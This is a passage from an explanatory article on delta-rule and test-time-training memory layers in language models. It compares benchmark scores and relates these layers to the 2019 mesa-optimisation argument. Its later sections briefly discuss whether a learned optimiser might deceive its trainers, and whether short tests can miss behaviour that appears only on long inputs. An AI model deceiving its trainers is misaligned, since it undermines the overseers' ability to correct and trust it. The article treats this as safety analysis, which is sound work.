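The factor in brackets removes old content only in the direction of the current key, so clearing a matrix with 64 columns would take at least 64 steps. Gated DeltaNet also multiplies the old state by a number that can be close to zero, so it can clear everything at once, like the forget gate in an LSTM.

Other designs do more computation per item. DeltaProduct applies several corrections for each item, and with four of them it processes text at about half the speed. *MesaNet*, from 2025, uses a second recurrent state to solve the least-squares problem, as the mesa-layer does. Test-time training layers, Titans and Atlas can replace the matrix with a small neural network. If $f_M$ is that network and $M$ its adjustable numbers, the basic update is

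$$
M_{\text{new}} = M - \beta\,\nabla_M \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f_M(k) - v \rVert^2
$$

When $f_M$ is a matrix, the update is the delta rule again. A network with several layers can store more complicated relationships between keys and values, but each step takes more computation. Despite the name "test-time training", $M$ is part of the state, like the changing matrices of the outer-product LSTM, and the weights that produce the keys, values and step sizes stay fixed.

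*MesaNet* (2025) compares several of these layers in language models. The table shows average scores on four of its tests (higher is better). The last row is for a transformer that can look back over only a few words or parts of words, and it shows how much these tests depend on earlier text.

| Network | Average score |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 42.2 |
| Mesa layers combined with Hawk, another recurrent design | 41.3 |
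| Gated DeltaNet | 40.8 |
| Mesa layers | 40.6 |
| DeltaNet | 40.2 |
| Mamba2 | 38.9 |
| Transformer with a window of 4 | 25.5 |

The layers that correct their errors came close to the full transformer, even though their memory has a fixed size. Solving the least-squares problem exactly was little better than taking a single gradient step, and Gated DeltaNet scored slightly higher than the mesa layers alone. Forgetting may therefore matter as much as fitting every earlier pair well. On other tests in the same comparison, even the transformer with a window of 4 scored only a few points below the rest, so those tests are a poor measure of memory.

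Bouhadjar and colleagues tested the role of each component on sequences from artificial grammars, interrupted by irrelevant items. Gates and fast forgetting helped the networks recall what they needed. The delta rule's matrix update was critical for generalisation but not necessary for ignoring the interruptions. Softmax attention still performed best, which the researchers attribute to its growing memory.

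### A designed objective and the 2019 argument

The 2019 argument was about objectives that a network acquires in training without anyone choosing them. In a delta-rule layer, the designers chose the objective, a squared error that is visible in the code. Training still determines much of what the layer does, because learned weights produce the keys, values and step sizes, so the designers don't know in advance what the layer will store.

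The objective is also very narrow. It measures whether the memory returns a given value for a given key, not how the network's output affects the world. Deceiving its trainers might help the kind of mesa-optimiser that people fear, but it could not reduce a delta-rule layer's error on a pair the layer has already received. One participant in the forum discussion made a similar point about the earlier transformer results, arguing that much of the concern about optimisers applies only when the objective depends on real-world consequences. Another replied that a system can be an optimiser without seeking power, as ordinary gradient descent shows.

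The local objective can still conflict with the training objective. If a document repeatedly gives the wrong date for a battle, a layer may store that date perfectly, and the network may then predict it where the correct date comes next. The layer has minimised its own error, but the network's loss has gone up. This conflict gives the network a false belief, like the bandit agents' mistaken assumption that the levers were linked, but it does not give the network a rival goal.

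The gradient steps that von Oswald and colleagues describe in trained transformers are closer to the 2019 argument in that nobody built them in. But their objective is just as narrow, because it concerns only how well an internal model predicts the sequence. These results count against doubts that networks can learn an optimisation procedure at all, but they are not direct evidence that networks learn to pursue goals in the world.

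A more practical safety concern is how much such networks can learn after training. A layer with a large memory can take in far more from a long input than a small LSTM, so tests on short inputs may miss behaviour that appears only later. Abram Demski's concern about control-type systems that learn also applies here. The same memory could support a search elsewhere in the network, as when the Sokoban agent kept its routes in its state. The objective of that search would have to come from training, and inspecting the regression formula in the memory layer would not reveal it.
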